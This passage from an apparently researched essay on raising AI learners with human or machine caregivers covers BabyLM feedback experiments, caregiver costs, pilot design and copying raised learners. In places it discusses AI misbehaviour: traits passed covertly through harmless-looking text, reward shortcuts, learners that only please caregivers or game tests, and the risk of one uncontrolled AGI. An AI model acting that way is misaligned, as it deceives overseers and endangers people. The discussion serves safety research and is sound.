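This comparison is the cleanest because the reward adds no outside text, so only the feedback differs. Two kinds of feedback made the student's own sentences more grammatical, but no kind consistently improved its scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses children's vocabulary. An artificial reward that directly penalised grammatical errors improved both the sentences and the scores. Training on rewards can therefore teach grammar, and parents' reactions probably failed to raise the scores consistently because they contain only indirect information about grammar.

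Liu and colleagues suggest that reused structure works because adults tend to repeat the parts of a child's sentence that are correct. Staying close to the child's meaning does harm for a similar reason. If a child says "the goat goed home", a parent may well answer "yes, the goat went home", which keeps the meaning and repairs the grammar. A child can compare the two sentences, but a student that receives only a high score cannot learn from that score that "goed" was wrong. Turing made the same complaint about teaching by reward and punishment.

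Feedback that hurts grammar may help in other ways. Warmth made the student's utterances longer, and staying close to the meaning led the student to use more nouns, verbs and other content words. Warmth is closer than grammar to what an upbringing is meant to teach, but these experiments didn't test whether it made the student kinder.

#### How soon a teacher can help

A baby gets replies from its first day, but these students need some language before feedback is useful. In the experiment with parents' reactions, feedback had erratic effects after 100,000 words of pretraining and much more consistent ones after a million, which is about eleven weeks of adult talk at the Denver rate. Storytelling needed somewhere between 20 and 50 million words, or four to eleven years. Salhan's group found that students with fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up a conversation. The threshold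 seems to depend on how much the student has to produce before it gets a response. A developer who wants a machine caregiver from the beginning of training would probably have to start with single words or short sentences.

### Caregiver talk written by a machine

A language model can also write both sides of the conversation in advance. GPT-4 wrote all of TinyDialogues, a collection of short conversations between caregivers and children of various ages. The collection relieves the shortage of real transcripts, since Feng and colleagues could use up to 200 million words of it, about seven times the English in CHILDES. But GPT-4 wrote the child's lines as well, so the student gets no responses to what it says, which are the main advantage of a teacher model.

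Feng and colleagues trained models on 10 million to 200 million tokens of these dialogues. Scores on all four tests rose by a roughly constant amount each time the text doubled, including on the test of world knowledge, where models trained on recordings of real families had shown no measurable learning. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the relationship between amount of text and score differed significantly for invented and real conversations. However, the models were trained on at most 2.8 million tokens of real conversation and at least 10 million tokens of invented conversation, so some of the difference may come from comparing different stages of learning.

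An earlier study by Feng's group, which Padovani and colleagues summarise, compared the two kinds of text more directly. Models trained on real talk with children did slightly worse on Zorro than models trained on synthetic data, and much worse on word similarity. Models probably learn more per word from GPT-4's dialogues because the dialogues are more varied and more like ordinary prose, but these qualities also make them less like the talk a child hears. According to Padovani and colleagues, GPT-4's lines are wordy and complicated, whereas real families talk in fragments.

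Jing Liu and Abdellah Fourtassi (2025) tested such imitation in *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction*. Llama 3 and GPT-4o came close to real caregivers in their words and sentences, but less so in how they carried on a conversation. They varied less than people do and echoed the other speaker too much. The echoing could spoil the most useful signal in the 2026 experiment. Parents reuse good sentences more often than bad ones, so a child can learn from which sentences they reuse, but a caregiver that echoes nearly everything gives no such hint.

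### Rewriting the training text as a childhood

Aydin and colleagues propose "model raising", in which a language model would retell all the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I". In one of their samples, a grandfather says that people will be kind to those who are kind to them, and the "I" replies that this makes sense. In another, the "I" reads about a scientist who faked data and reflects on how one lie led to more.

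Aydin and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate thousands of authors, including cruel and dishonest ones, and that later training only hides this. If the model instead learns every fact through one character with settled values, it should find it harder to use the facts without the values. The student would learn to predict the scripted conversations as text rather than converse live from the first token, because Aydin and colleagues think basic language has to come first.

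The proposal came without an experiment, but other work is relevant to parts of it. TinyDialogues shows that models can learn from invented family conversations. Aydin and colleagues cite *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, 2023), which introduced human preferences during pretraining rather than afterwards. It reported that this reduced undesirable output, such as offensive text, much more than the usual method of correcting a model after pretraining.

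Korbak's result supports teaching values early, but it doesn't test whether a first-person story helps. To test that, a developer could rewrite the same body of text in two ways, once as a first-person life story and once in the third person with the same moral content. After training a model on each version, the developer could measure how much further training it takes to remove the values. If both models needed the same amount, the first-person childhood would not have made the values harder to remove.

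### The teacher's own upbringing

The main objection to a machine caregiver is that the student's small word count leaves out the huge amount of text used to train the teacher. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times BabyLM's limit of 100 million words. A human parent also has prior experience with language, but at the Denver rate, adults have spoken only about 140 million words near a person by age 30. Claiming that a student learned from a child's amount of language is misleading unless the claim includes the teacher's training.

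How much of the hidden budget reaches the student depends on the kind of response the teacher gives. Three scores from 0 to 3 can convey at most six bits, so the scores for all 331,200 stories gave the student at most two million bits, or about 250 kilobytes. A teacher that rewrites every sentence can pass on far more, and in model raising everything the student learns has gone through the teacher. Under BabyLM's 2026 rules, set out by Choshen and colleagues, the teacher's own training text counts towards the limit if the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to words. If the student receives only text, that text counts but the teacher's training text does not.

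For a developer who cares about the result rather than efficiency, the larger problem is that the student's values come from the teacher. Aydin and colleagues want to raise models because they consider the values of today's chatbots superficial, yet they would use those chatbots to write the childhood. They reply that such a model behaves badly mainly when someone manipulates it, so it would write decent material in a protected setting. They also expect the student to absorb that decency more deeply than the teacher did.

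The best argument for a machine caregiver is that a developer could check a good one once and then use it without limit. The developer could test it in a million conversations before it talked to a learner, which is impossible with a human nanny. Its parameters would then stay fixed, so it wouldn't get tired or change its mind.

The argument works fairly well for rewriting a library, where the developer chooses the input and can inspect the output. It is weaker for live interaction, because the student writes the teacher's input. Choshen and colleagues report that hate speech from students trained on the earlier BabyLM text made long conversations with a teacher hard to sustain. A teacher that behaves well with polite testers may behave differently with such a student.

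Reward training also reinforces whatever the teacher scores highly, even when the score is a mistake. Mayer Martins and colleagues had to refine their teacher's instructions to discourage shortcuts and bring its scores closer to their own judgement. Checking the teacher on ordinary stories before training can't show how it will score the peculiar ones a student may produce after 300,000 attempts at a higher score.

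A student model can pick up its teacher model's traits from text that looks harmless. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the original model came to favour owls after training on the lists, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect didn't appear when teacher and student came from different original models. A small student that starts from random parameters may therefore not pick up traits this way, but a developer who builds the student from a copy of the teacher can't rely on reading the text to find out which traits it will pass on.

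The checks would therefore have to continue throughout the upbringing, and people would have to do some of the checks for anything subtler than grammar. Reading every hundredth story in the storytelling experiment, at one minute each, would take a person 55 hours.

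## Supplying live human caregivers to one learner

If people have to keep checking a machine caregiver's work, a developer could consider having them do the caregiving instead. A child is awake for about 21,900 hours in the first five years, and an adult has to be in charge throughout. A developer could try to pay caregivers to cover all of those hours for a single learner.

### A rota for five years

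A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the plan needs 11 person-years of work, or 2.2 full-time employees for five years. Three is more realistic, because they would work 30,000 hours in that time, which leaves 8,100 hours for illness, training and times when two of them are present.

That overlap is useful because small children can overhear thousands of hours of adults talking to each other, and a caregiver who is alone with the learner supplies almost none of this. Recordings could supply the rest of the overheard speech.

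The rota also determines how many close relationships the learner can form. If caregivers work 12 hours a day, or 84 hours a week, one person could take 40 hours, a second 28 and a third 16. The main caregiver would then cover 48% of the week, a little less than the share of close care that BaYaka mothers give their infants. As in BaYaka camps, a second person would do much of the rest. Splitting the week evenly among a dozen part-time workers would cost about the same, but it would be unlike any childhood described so far. It will probably be harder to keep the same three people for five years than to find them.

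Hired adults can't supply the company of other children, which takes up much of the day for !Xun and Baka three- and four-year-olds. To provide it, a developer would need a nursery or several families to cooperate, and the parents would want to know a lot about the machine before agreeing.

Unlike parents, a developer can also pause the learner while the caregiver does other things. Paying for only the middle estimate of care time, 6,700 hours, would cut the plan to about 3.4 person-years, but the learner would lose whatever it gets from supervision time.

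### What the hours cost

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that American childcare workers earned a median of $16.82 an hour in May 2025, and preschool teachers earned $18.34. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, the lowest-paid tenth of childcare workers earn $11.66 or less an hour and the highest-paid tenth earn $22.12 or more.

AI developers already hire people for another kind of teaching, as "AI trainers" who write, grade and correct the material that models learn from. *AI Trainer Salary*, a page by Mercor, which supplies such workers, gives average pay of about $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Fortune (2026), citing Mercor's website, gives an average of $86 an hour for the company's own skilled contractors.

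| Worker | Hourly pay | 21,900 hours | 30,000 hours (three full-time staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare worker, lowest-paid tenth | $11.66 | $255,000 | $350,000 |
| Childcare worker, median | $16.82 | $368,000 | $505,000 |
| Preschool teacher, median | $18.34 | $402,000 | $550,000 |
| Childcare worker, best-paid tenth | $22.12 | $484,000 | $664,000 |
| AI trainer, average | $31 | $679,000 | $930,000 |
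| Skilled AI trainer, average | $86 | $1.88 million | $2.58 million |

These totals cover only pay. An employer would also pay for payroll taxes, benefits, rent and management, and an agency such as Mercor takes a share of what its clients pay. Doubling the highest total to allow for these costs gives about $5.2 million.

The higher rates might not buy better care. Skilled trainers earn $86 an hour for their knowledge of law, medicine or finance, which is of little use with a learner that needs the care a small child needs. An experienced nursery worker at $22 an hour may well be the better choice. The main reason to pay more is to keep the same people for five years.

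### What developers already spend

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million. The 21,900 hours would cost less than 0.1% of that at the median childcare wage and about 0.4% at the skilled trainers' rate. Grok 4's cost isn't unusual. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

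A developer's total spending is larger still. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts that expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $2.1 million an hour. At that rate, 55 minutes of spending would cover an entire early childhood of care at the skilled trainers' pay, and 11 minutes would cover it at the median childcare wage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing.

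#### Paid human feedback

Developers also buy human labour on the necessary scale. Fortune reports that Mercor pays its experts about $2 million a day. At $86 an hour, that buys around 23,000 hours of work each day, slightly more than the number of hours a child is awake in five years.

Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The article attributes about 91% of that to makers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. Mercor is only one of several such suppliers.

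The number of people available is harder to judge. Mercor's chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company has more than five million experts in its network. Split among all of them, $2 million a day would be 40 cents each, so most of them can't be working on any given day. The 30,000 contractors Mercor told Fortune it had hired in 2025 are a better guide to the active workforce, and that is far more than the three people the plan needs.

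The work has little in common with childcare. Fortune describes contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade an AI system on tasks such as drafting a legal brief or writing a financial memo. They choose their own hours, and a project lasts weeks or months. A contractor may never work with the same version of a model twice, and the model cannot identify who is grading it. The spending shows that developers can afford the hours, but it doesn't show that they know how to hire for a five-year relationship.

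#### People who steer robots

Robot operators come closer, because they spend whole days with a machine that has a body. An operator wears a headset or holds controllers and moves the robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while the system records the camera images and joint positions. A model then learns to produce similar movements without an operator.

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes one of the larger public collections of robot demonstrations. Operators for the Chinese robot maker AgiBot used about 100 robots to record more than a million demonstrations of 217 tasks, totaling nearly 3,000 hours. In November 2025, the American company Generalist announced that it had trained a model called GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of people handling real objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, it collects a childhood's worth of waking hours in just over two weeks, though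 some of the data comes from devices other than robots.

During these hours the robot has a person's full attention, but the person decides everything it does. The robot never reaches for something on its own and finds out how someone reacts. An upbringing would need a similar number of hours in which the machine chooses its own actions and the person responds.

AI developers could therefore afford live caregivers for one learner. Even ten complete upbringings at the skilled trainers' rate would cost about $19 million, or 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of what Grok 4 cost to train.

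### The time it takes

Byrnes objects that live caregivers would slow the learner down. Computer chips switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than evolution at making the parts of a brain work in parallel, a brain-like system could run 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. Byrnes warns that the real speed-up could be much lower or higher.

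Caregivers can't talk 1,000 times faster than normal, so the middle estimate for speech addressed to a child in five years, 1,340 hours, would take 56 days even if they talked nonstop in shifts. Byrnes concludes that live interaction would take up most of the training time, and that developers who convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they could skip it would gain a large advantage over those who didn't.

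How strong this argument is depends on the speed-up. If the learner runs at human speed during live sessions and at full speed the rest of the time, the total is:

> elapsed time = live hours + (remaining hours of experience ÷ speed-up)

For five years of waking experience, that gives:

| Learner's speed | No live hours | 1,340 live hours (speech to the child) | 6,700 live hours (care) | 21,900 live hours (everything) |
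|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 91 days | 142 days | 343 days | 913 days |
| 100 times human | 9 days | 64 days | 286 days | 913 days |
| 1,000 times human | 22 hours | 57 days | 280 days | 913 days |

Live talk makes the upbringing about 60 times as long for a learner running at 1,000 times human speed, and about 55% longer for one running at ten times human speed. The last column assumes the learner never sleeps. On the rota with 12-hour days, the full plan would take five years.

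Developers would probably have to slow the learner down for live sessions. If the learner ran at 1,000 times human speed, a caregiver who took one second to respond would seem to it to take about 17 minutes. The babbling experiment suggests that responses have to come much sooner than that.

Today's largest models also take more than a week to train. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 would take a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, 246 million hours. On 200,000 such chips, it would take 51 days, almost as long as the live talk. A developer with a training run that long could in principle hold the conversations during it. But the learner would have to be able to use them from the first day, and the student models in the teacher experiments needed a good deal of ordinary text first.

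#### Several attempts, and rivals who don't wait

Training also has to be repeated many times before it works, as Turing expected for child machines and Byrnes expects for brain-like ones. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and about 10% of that went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. If an upbringing took ten attempts in a row, 56 days of live talk would become a year and a half.

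A developer could hire ten teams and raise ten differently designed learners at once, which would cost more money but take no longer. Short trials could also eliminate bad designs early. But if a fault appears late in an upbringing, the developer can correct it only by starting another upbringing, and hiring more people won't make that one shorter.

Leading developers now release models within weeks of each other, so a delay of 56 days could let several rivals release something better. A developer who took five years would finish with a learner whose design its rivals had abandoned long before.

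For these reasons Byrnes would minimise live interaction, provided the learner still ends up with good values. He suggests that it might watch videos instead, with people labelling which characters deserve admiration. Children tend to imitate people they admire, and parents can't ensure that their child admires them rather than the class bully. Byrnes thinks a developer might be able to set the learner's admiration directly. He doesn't claim to know that this would work.

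Competition is a good reason to expect developers to skip live interaction, but it is weak evidence that an upbringing can do without it. If live interaction turns out to be necessary, a developer who skips it will reach the market first with a machine that may treat people as Byrnes's wolf does. Waiting would not put a developer at a disadvantage if every developer had to wait, for example because governments required it, but governments would first need evidence that waiting helps.

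### A learner that can use a caregiver

Caregivers would achieve nothing with a learner that couldn't respond to them or remember what they did. In *A Marr-Inspired Framework for Raising “Good” Robots*, Hamburg, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) describe what they think a machine needs before people can raise it. Their robot would have a body, keep learning from its own interactions throughout its life, and pursue prosocial goals, which take other people's good into account.

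#### A body, or something that does its job

Caregivers need something to respond to. Parents and infants coordinate mainly through their hands, but a caregiver can't see where a learner is reaching or looking if it communicates only through a text box, so the caregiver has to start every interaction or wait for the learner to type.

A robot is the direct solution, and the price is falling. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a household humanoid, at $20,000, about the cost of ten weeks of the rota at the median childcare wage. 1X offers to have an employee steer Neo remotely through chores it can't yet do. It is much less clear that such a robot could offer what a baby does when someone picks it up. Few robots have enough sensors in their skin to register the contact a carried infant gets.

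A cheaper substitute is to give the learner a simulated body in a virtual room, where the caregiver appears as a figure whose hands and eyes move with the caregiver's own. The two could still point, show each other things and take turns. Human toddlers learned less from a responsive person on a screen than from one in the room, but a learner that had only ever known the virtual room might not have that difficulty.

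#### Learning that continues

A typical chatbot's parameters stay fixed after training, so 1,340 hours with a caregiver would not change them. The chatbot can use what the caregiver tells it only while that text is still in its input, or if a separate program saves notes for later.

The learner therefore has to learn quickly as it goes along, because caregivers say most things only once. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, so a week of learning about sharing might damage last month's learning about promises. Developers could save each day's sessions and train the learner on them overnight, mixed with older ones. This would work for facts, but the learner would repeat the same mistake all day, and the caregiver would see no sign that correcting it had helped.

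Continual learning also makes an upbringing harder to protect, since the learner will go on changing after it leaves its caregivers.

#### A reason to care about the response

The third requirement is the least developed. Hamburg and colleagues build on active inference, a theory in which an agent tries to reduce surprise. When the world doesn't match its predictions, the agent either revises them or acts to make the world fit them. Built-in expectations about preferred outcomes take the place of a reward. An agent that expected the people around it to be content would be "surprised" by a crying child and try to do something about it.

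This expresses a drive neatly, but someone still has to specify the drive. In a simulation by Hamburg and colleagues, an agent applies what it learned from one helpful behaviour to another. The simulation doesn't show where a general wish to help would come from. They also write that agents learn their own preferences, which could be a problem if an agent learns to prefer other things, such as chess, to people.

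They base part of their case on the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves by favouring less aggressive and more cooperative individuals, and they describe a good robot as "a domesticated robot". The comparison with domestication fits Byrnes's argument better than the usual idea of upbringing. Dogs can live in a family because breeding changed their drives over many generations, so the family's affection works on an animal already suited to it. Nobody can yet give a machine the human equivalent of those drives, so a developer who hired caregivers today would not have a suitable learner for them to raise.

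### How people treat a machine pupil

Even a suitable learner might not get the treatment a child gets. In *People Modify Their Tutoring Behavior in Robot-Directed Interaction for Action Learning*, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2009) asked adults to demonstrate simple actions to infants of 8 to 11 months, to other adults, and to a simulated robot whose gaze followed whatever was most eye-catching. People moved their hands more slowly for infants than for adults, and adapted to the robot by moving more slowly still. But their behaviour towards the robot developed differently over the session, and Vollmer's group concluded that it needed to give better feedback before people would fully accept it as a partner.

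Kerstin Fischer and colleagues (2011) made a similar comparison in *Mindful Tutors*. Parents explained everyday objects to infants who couldn't yet talk, and other adults explained the same objects to a simulated robot. The two groups' speech and demonstrations differed considerably on almost every measure. In both studies the robot was on a screen and the sessions were short, so people might behave more naturally with a well-designed robot after a few weeks. Still, the studies are good evidence that a developer can't assume people will interact with a machine for an hour the way they would with a baby.

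People also give rewards in ways that a standard learning algorithm doesn't account for. In *Teachable Robots* (2008), Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people train a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative signals. The algorithm treated each signal as feedback on the robot's last action. But many people also used praise to encourage what they wanted the robot to do next, for example by rewarding the bowl it should pick up, and they gave more praise than criticism overall. The robot learned faster when Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to guide it. An artificial learner could similarly learn the wrong lesson from a caregiver's warmth if its designers misunderstood what people mean by it.

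#### After the first few weeks

Interest in a robot often fades, and fades sooner if the robot is predictable. *Socialization Between Toddlers and Robots at an Early Childhood Education Center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007) describes a study that put a small humanoid robot called QRIO in a nursery classroom for 45 sessions over five months. The toddlers interacted with it better over time and came to treat it more like another child than a toy. The quality of the interaction fell when the researchers limited QRIO to a repetitive dance, and recovered when they restored its full range of behaviour.

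Takayuki Kanda and colleagues (2004) found a quicker decline in a Japanese primary school, where children crowded around two English-speaking robots in the first week and largely lost interest in the second week. Adults aren't much more likely to keep using a robot at home. Maartje de Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and recorded why some people refused to use them or gave up (*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, 2017). They concluded that enjoyment attracts people at first, but they keep using a robot only if it is useful.

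Parents keep caring for babies even though babies aren't useful to them. Paid caregivers will turn up whether or not the learner interests them, but wages don't guarantee that they will respond as promptly and affectionately as BaYaka adults do to a crying infant. The learner probably has to help hold their interest by changing visibly from month to month and showing what it has understood.

Another risk is that other children may mistreat the learner. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Dražen Brščić and colleagues, 2015) describes children in a Japanese shopping centre who blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes hit it when no adult was nearby. A learner that learns about people from such encounters could draw conclusions that nobody intended. However, human children also meet some cruelty, and an upbringing without any conflict might leave a learner unprepared.

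A developer can measure the interaction that caregivers provide. A microphone on the robot would provide the same counts as a recorder in a child's vest, and cameras could time how quickly someone responds when the learner reaches for something or calls out. Children in the random clips were addressed for 3.66 minutes an hour, so if caregivers address the robot for only one minute an hour, the developer will know that it is getting much less speech than those children did. A person also needs to listen to some of the recordings to tell real replies from accidental ones.

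### A pilot that could show an effect

Before hiring caregivers for five years, a developer should run a pilot to test whether they make any difference. The pilot has to start many identical learners and vary only what happens to them, because raising one robot with one team wouldn't show how the same robot would have turned out without that team.

| Condition | What the learner receives | What responds to it |
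|---|---|---|
| Live caregivers | People in the room, real or virtual | The people |
| Recordings | Recordings of another learner's live sessions | Nothing |
| Teacher model | A language model that speaks and acts through a similar figure | The model |
| None | Extra solitary practice of the same length | Only objects |

The recordings should come from the pilot's own live sessions. The learner given recordings then encounters the same people, words and gestures, in the same quantities, as the learner in the live sessions, but only the live learner can influence what happens. The babbling experiment made the same kind of comparison using mothers' recorded responses. All four groups should get the same ordinary training before the pilot starts.

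Each kind of interaction should be tested at several doses, for instance 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. American infants learned a Mandarin sound contrast after only five hours of live Mandarin, so 10 hours might be enough to affect some narrow skill. A dose of 1,000 hours is about three-quarters of the 1,340 hours of speech that a small child hears in five years, but less than 5% of the child's waking hours in that time.

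Each dose needs several runs because identical designs can turn out differently by chance. Five runs of each of three kinds of interaction at three doses would require 45 learners, and five more with no interaction bring the total to 50. The live sessions would take 5,550 hours, which would cost $93,000 at the median childcare wage or $477,000 at the skilled trainers' rate. The longest runs would last 25 weeks if each learner received as many hours a week as one full-time caregiver works.

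Even with five runs per group, a comparison between live caregivers and recordings at a single dose would reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations or more. Combining all three doses would lower that threshold to about one. The developer should decide in advance which comparisons count and add runs if the first results vary a lot. Each learner should also have more than one caregiver, assigned at random, so that one gifted caregiver doesn't determine the result.

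#### Testing conduct with strangers

The pilot should include language tests such as BLiMP, partly because they are cheap and allow comparison with other work. A learner could do well on them and still be unpleasant to live with, so the pilot should also test conduct. Those tests should use people the learner has never met, since it might have learned only to please its caregivers. Neither these people nor the judges who score the sessions should know which condition a learner came from.

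Psychologists already have suitable tests for small children. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop a clothes peg while hanging up washing and reach for it unsuccessfully. Most of their 18-month-olds helped in at least one task of this kind. In a control version, the adult threw the peg down on purpose, and the children seldom handed it back. A machine that returns the dropped pegs but not the thrown ones has taken some account of what the person wants, rather than just learning to fetch.

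In later, harder tests, a stranger might offer the learner something it wants in exchange for breaking another person's tower, or ask who broke the tower when only the learner knows. In some tests, the learner should have no sign that anyone is watching, as in Kochanska's research on conscience. The developer should then leave every learner in ordinary surroundings without its caregivers for a month and repeat the tests after that month, because Byrnes expects much of what a childhood teaches to wear off.

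If live caregivers and recordings produced equally good conduct, that would support Byrnes's preference for watching, and developers could save the 56 days. If live caregivers did better than recordings but no better than the teacher model, responses would matter but might not have to come from people. If live caregivers clearly did better than both, that would be the first real evidence for paying them. If the learners with no interaction did as well as the rest, either the interaction contributed nothing or this learner couldn't use it.

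Removing the social instincts from a few learners would help distinguish between those last two explanations. Byrnes's formula predicts that live caregivers will improve the conduct of learners with the instincts and do little for learners without them. Five extra runs of 100 live hours each would provide a first test and cost another $43,000 at the skilled trainers' rate.

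## From one raised learner to many copies

A company that raised one learner would want to sell thousands or millions of them. It could copy that learner, or give every learner its own upbringing. It could also split a single learner into copies that talk to different people at the same time, then merge what they learned. These plans need very different amounts of human time, so a claim that an upbringing "scales" means little unless the developer says which plan it would use.

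The table compares copying one raised learner with raising each learner separately. It assumes that an adult, paid the median American childcare wage, is present for all 21,900 waking hours of the first five years.

| | Attended hours | Full-time caregivers for five years | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, with any number of copies | 21,900 | 2.2 | $368,000 |
| 1,000 separate upbringings | 21.9 million | 2,190 | $368 million |
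| 1 million separate upbringings | 21.9 billion | 2.19 million | $368 billion |

### Copying one raised learner

If a developer makes a million copies of one learner, the five years of care come to 79 seconds of caregiver time per copy.

But every copy inherits the original's faults along with what it learned. Suppose that one upbringing in a hundred goes wrong in a way that the developer's tests miss, and that each upbringing goes wrong independently of the others. Among 1,000 machines, the average number of bad ones is then ten whichever plan the developer chooses, but the risks are very different:

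| How the developer gets 1,000 machines | Chance that at least one is bad | Chance that all are bad |
|---|---|---|
| One upbringing, 1,000 copies | 1% | 1% |
| 100 upbringings, ten copies of each | 63% | Almost zero |
| 1,000 upbringings | Almost 100% | Almost zero |

Copying one raised machine is safer than raising each one separately if a single bad machine could do irreparable damage, but less safe if the good machines could stop a few bad ones. Some AI safety researchers argue that one out-of-control AGI would be enough to wipe out humanity, and Byrnes finds this plausible.

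The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because all 1,000 learners would have the same innate drives. A mistake in those drives would affect them all, however many people raised them. Separate upbringings protect only against faults learned from experience, such as a habit of flattery that a caregiver kept rewarding.

A developer could also raise ten learners and copy the best, for about $3.7 million in pay. This is a sensible use of the money, since Turing and Byrnes both expect early attempts to fail. But the learner with the best test results may only be better at passing tests, and every copy would then have the same fault.

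### Raising each learner separately

A large developer could afford 1,000 separate upbringings, which would cost less than Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for training Grok 4. They would require 2,190 caregivers, far fewer than the 30,000 contractors Mercor had in 2025. The main difficulty would be keeping those caregivers for five years.

A developer could not supply a million upbringings. They would require about twice as many caregivers as the United States has childcare workers, and the developer would have to outbid parents to hire them. The caregivers' pay alone would be nearly three times the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in 2026.

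Putting three learners with each caregiver, as British nurseries are allowed to do with children under two, would cut the number of caregivers to 730,000. The learners would also have company of their own age. But each would have the caregiver's undivided attention for at most a third of the time, and the learners might teach each other habits that people dislike.

The first raised learners could also help bring up later ones. A commenter made a similar suggestion to Byrnes, that well-behaved models from one generation could serve as company for the next. Byrnes replied that a developer who had trained one AGI with human-like values would already have succeeded. If its values were slightly wrong, he expected each generation to drift further from human values. His first point is a good argument for copying, because a copy reproduces the parameters exactly, which a new upbringing would not.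 Using raised learners to bring up others makes sense mainly for a developer who wants variety and can check for drift.

### Ten conversations at once

Byrnes suggests in a footnote that live interaction might take less time than it seems. Ten copies of a learner could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developer would then combine the changes from all ten into one learner. Byrnes thinks this might teach the learner almost as much as ten successive hours of conversation, especially if the conversations were about different topics.

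This would greatly weaken his own objection that live caregivers take too long. For a learner that runs at 1,000 times human speed when it is alone, the time for five years of waking experience becomes:

> elapsed time = (live hours ÷ conversations at once) + (remaining hours ÷ 1,000)

| Conversations at once | 1,340 live hours (speech to the child) | 6,700 live hours (care) | 21,900 live hours (everything) |
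|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 days | 280 days | 913 days |
| 10 | 6.4 days | 29 days | 91 days |
| 100 | 34 hours | 3.4 days | 9.1 days |

The developer still pays for the same number of caregiver hours. Only the waiting time falls.

#### When parallel hours equal successive ones

Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the changes that two conversations make to a learner's parameters. Each change depends on the state of the learner when the conversation begins:

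> in succession: total change = d₁(start) + d₂(start + d₁)
>
> in parallel: total change = d₁(start) + d₂(start)

The two totals are equal only if the second conversation would have taught the learner the same thing without the first. This is roughly true if one conversation is about boats and the other is about birthdays. But if the learner finds out what a promise is in the first conversation, and the second person would then have explained why promises matter, what the second conversation teaches depends on the first.

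The difference grows with how much each copy changes before merging. If an hour of conversation changes the learner only slightly, the next hour will go much the same with or without it. Merging every hour should therefore lose less than merging every month. Parallel conversations should also work better late in an upbringing, when each hour adds little to what the learner knows. Having 21,900 copies each attend one hour would not work, because every copy would start its only conversation as a newborn.

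The developer also has to decide how to combine the changes from the copies. Suppose a learner that interrupts people spends an hour with each of ten people. If the hours are successive, it would mostly learn to stop from the first correction or two, and the later people would have little to complain about. If ten copies spend those hours in parallel, they all make the same mistake and receive the same correction. If the developer adds up the changes, the learner may learn not to speak at all. Averaging the changes avoids this, but it shrinks anything that only one copy learned to a tenth of its size.

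Some evidence suggests that merging can work. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two small networks on different samples of handwritten digits, then averaged their parameters. The averaged network did better than either original when both had started from the same parameters, but much worse when they had started from different ones. This is encouraging, because copies of one learner do start from the same parameters. But what the networks learned did not affect which digits they saw next, whereas a person's next remark depends on what the learner has just done.

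Parallel conversations would also spread the learner's time across many more caregivers. Ten conversations running day and night would take 1,680 hours of work a week, or 42 full-time caregivers. Each caregiver, working 40 hours a week, would supply 2.4% of the learner's company, compared with 48% for the main caregiver on the rota for a single learner. If close attachment to a few people matters to the result, ten parallel hours are a poor substitute for ten successive ones, however well the merging works.

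### After the copies leave home

Raising one learner and copying it would be enough if the copies stopped learning at release. Today's chatbots learn almost nothing after release, but a brain-like AGI would keep learning.

This is why Byrnes, in his January 2026 revision, suggests mostly forgetting about the childhood environment. Engineers who train reinforcement learners are used to choosing the training environment, but an AGI that keeps learning would also learn from the real world, which nobody can design. The AGI's behaviour would come to depend on its innate drives and its actual surroundings.

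A copy's later experience could quickly outweigh its upbringing. A copy that ran without a break at human speed would accumulate another 21,900 hours in two and a half years. At 1,000 times human speed, this would take 22 hours. This comparison counts every hour equally, but some hours probably matter more than others. Early lessons might fade, or they might last because the learner interprets later experience in light of them.

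I think the most important question is whether a childhood affects what the learner seeks out later. A copy that has learned to enjoy people's company will keep choosing it, and each pleasant interaction will strengthen the preference, whereas a copy that was polite only because its caregivers insisted has no such reason to continue. Byrnes would probably attribute most of this effect to innate drives.

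The copies will also diverge. One may spend its days with a patient nurse and another with someone selling fake medicines, and testing the original before release can't show what either will be like a year later. Owners may prefer the second copy if it earns more. Byrnes expects competitive pressure to replace generous AGIs with selfish and ruthless ones, which would happen even if every copy started with good values.

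A developer could freeze the parameters, but then the copies couldn't learn their jobs. The developer could instead regularly restore each copy to its state at release, but this erases useful experience along with the harmful kind and doesn't change the surroundings that caused the trouble.

#### What continuing contact would cost

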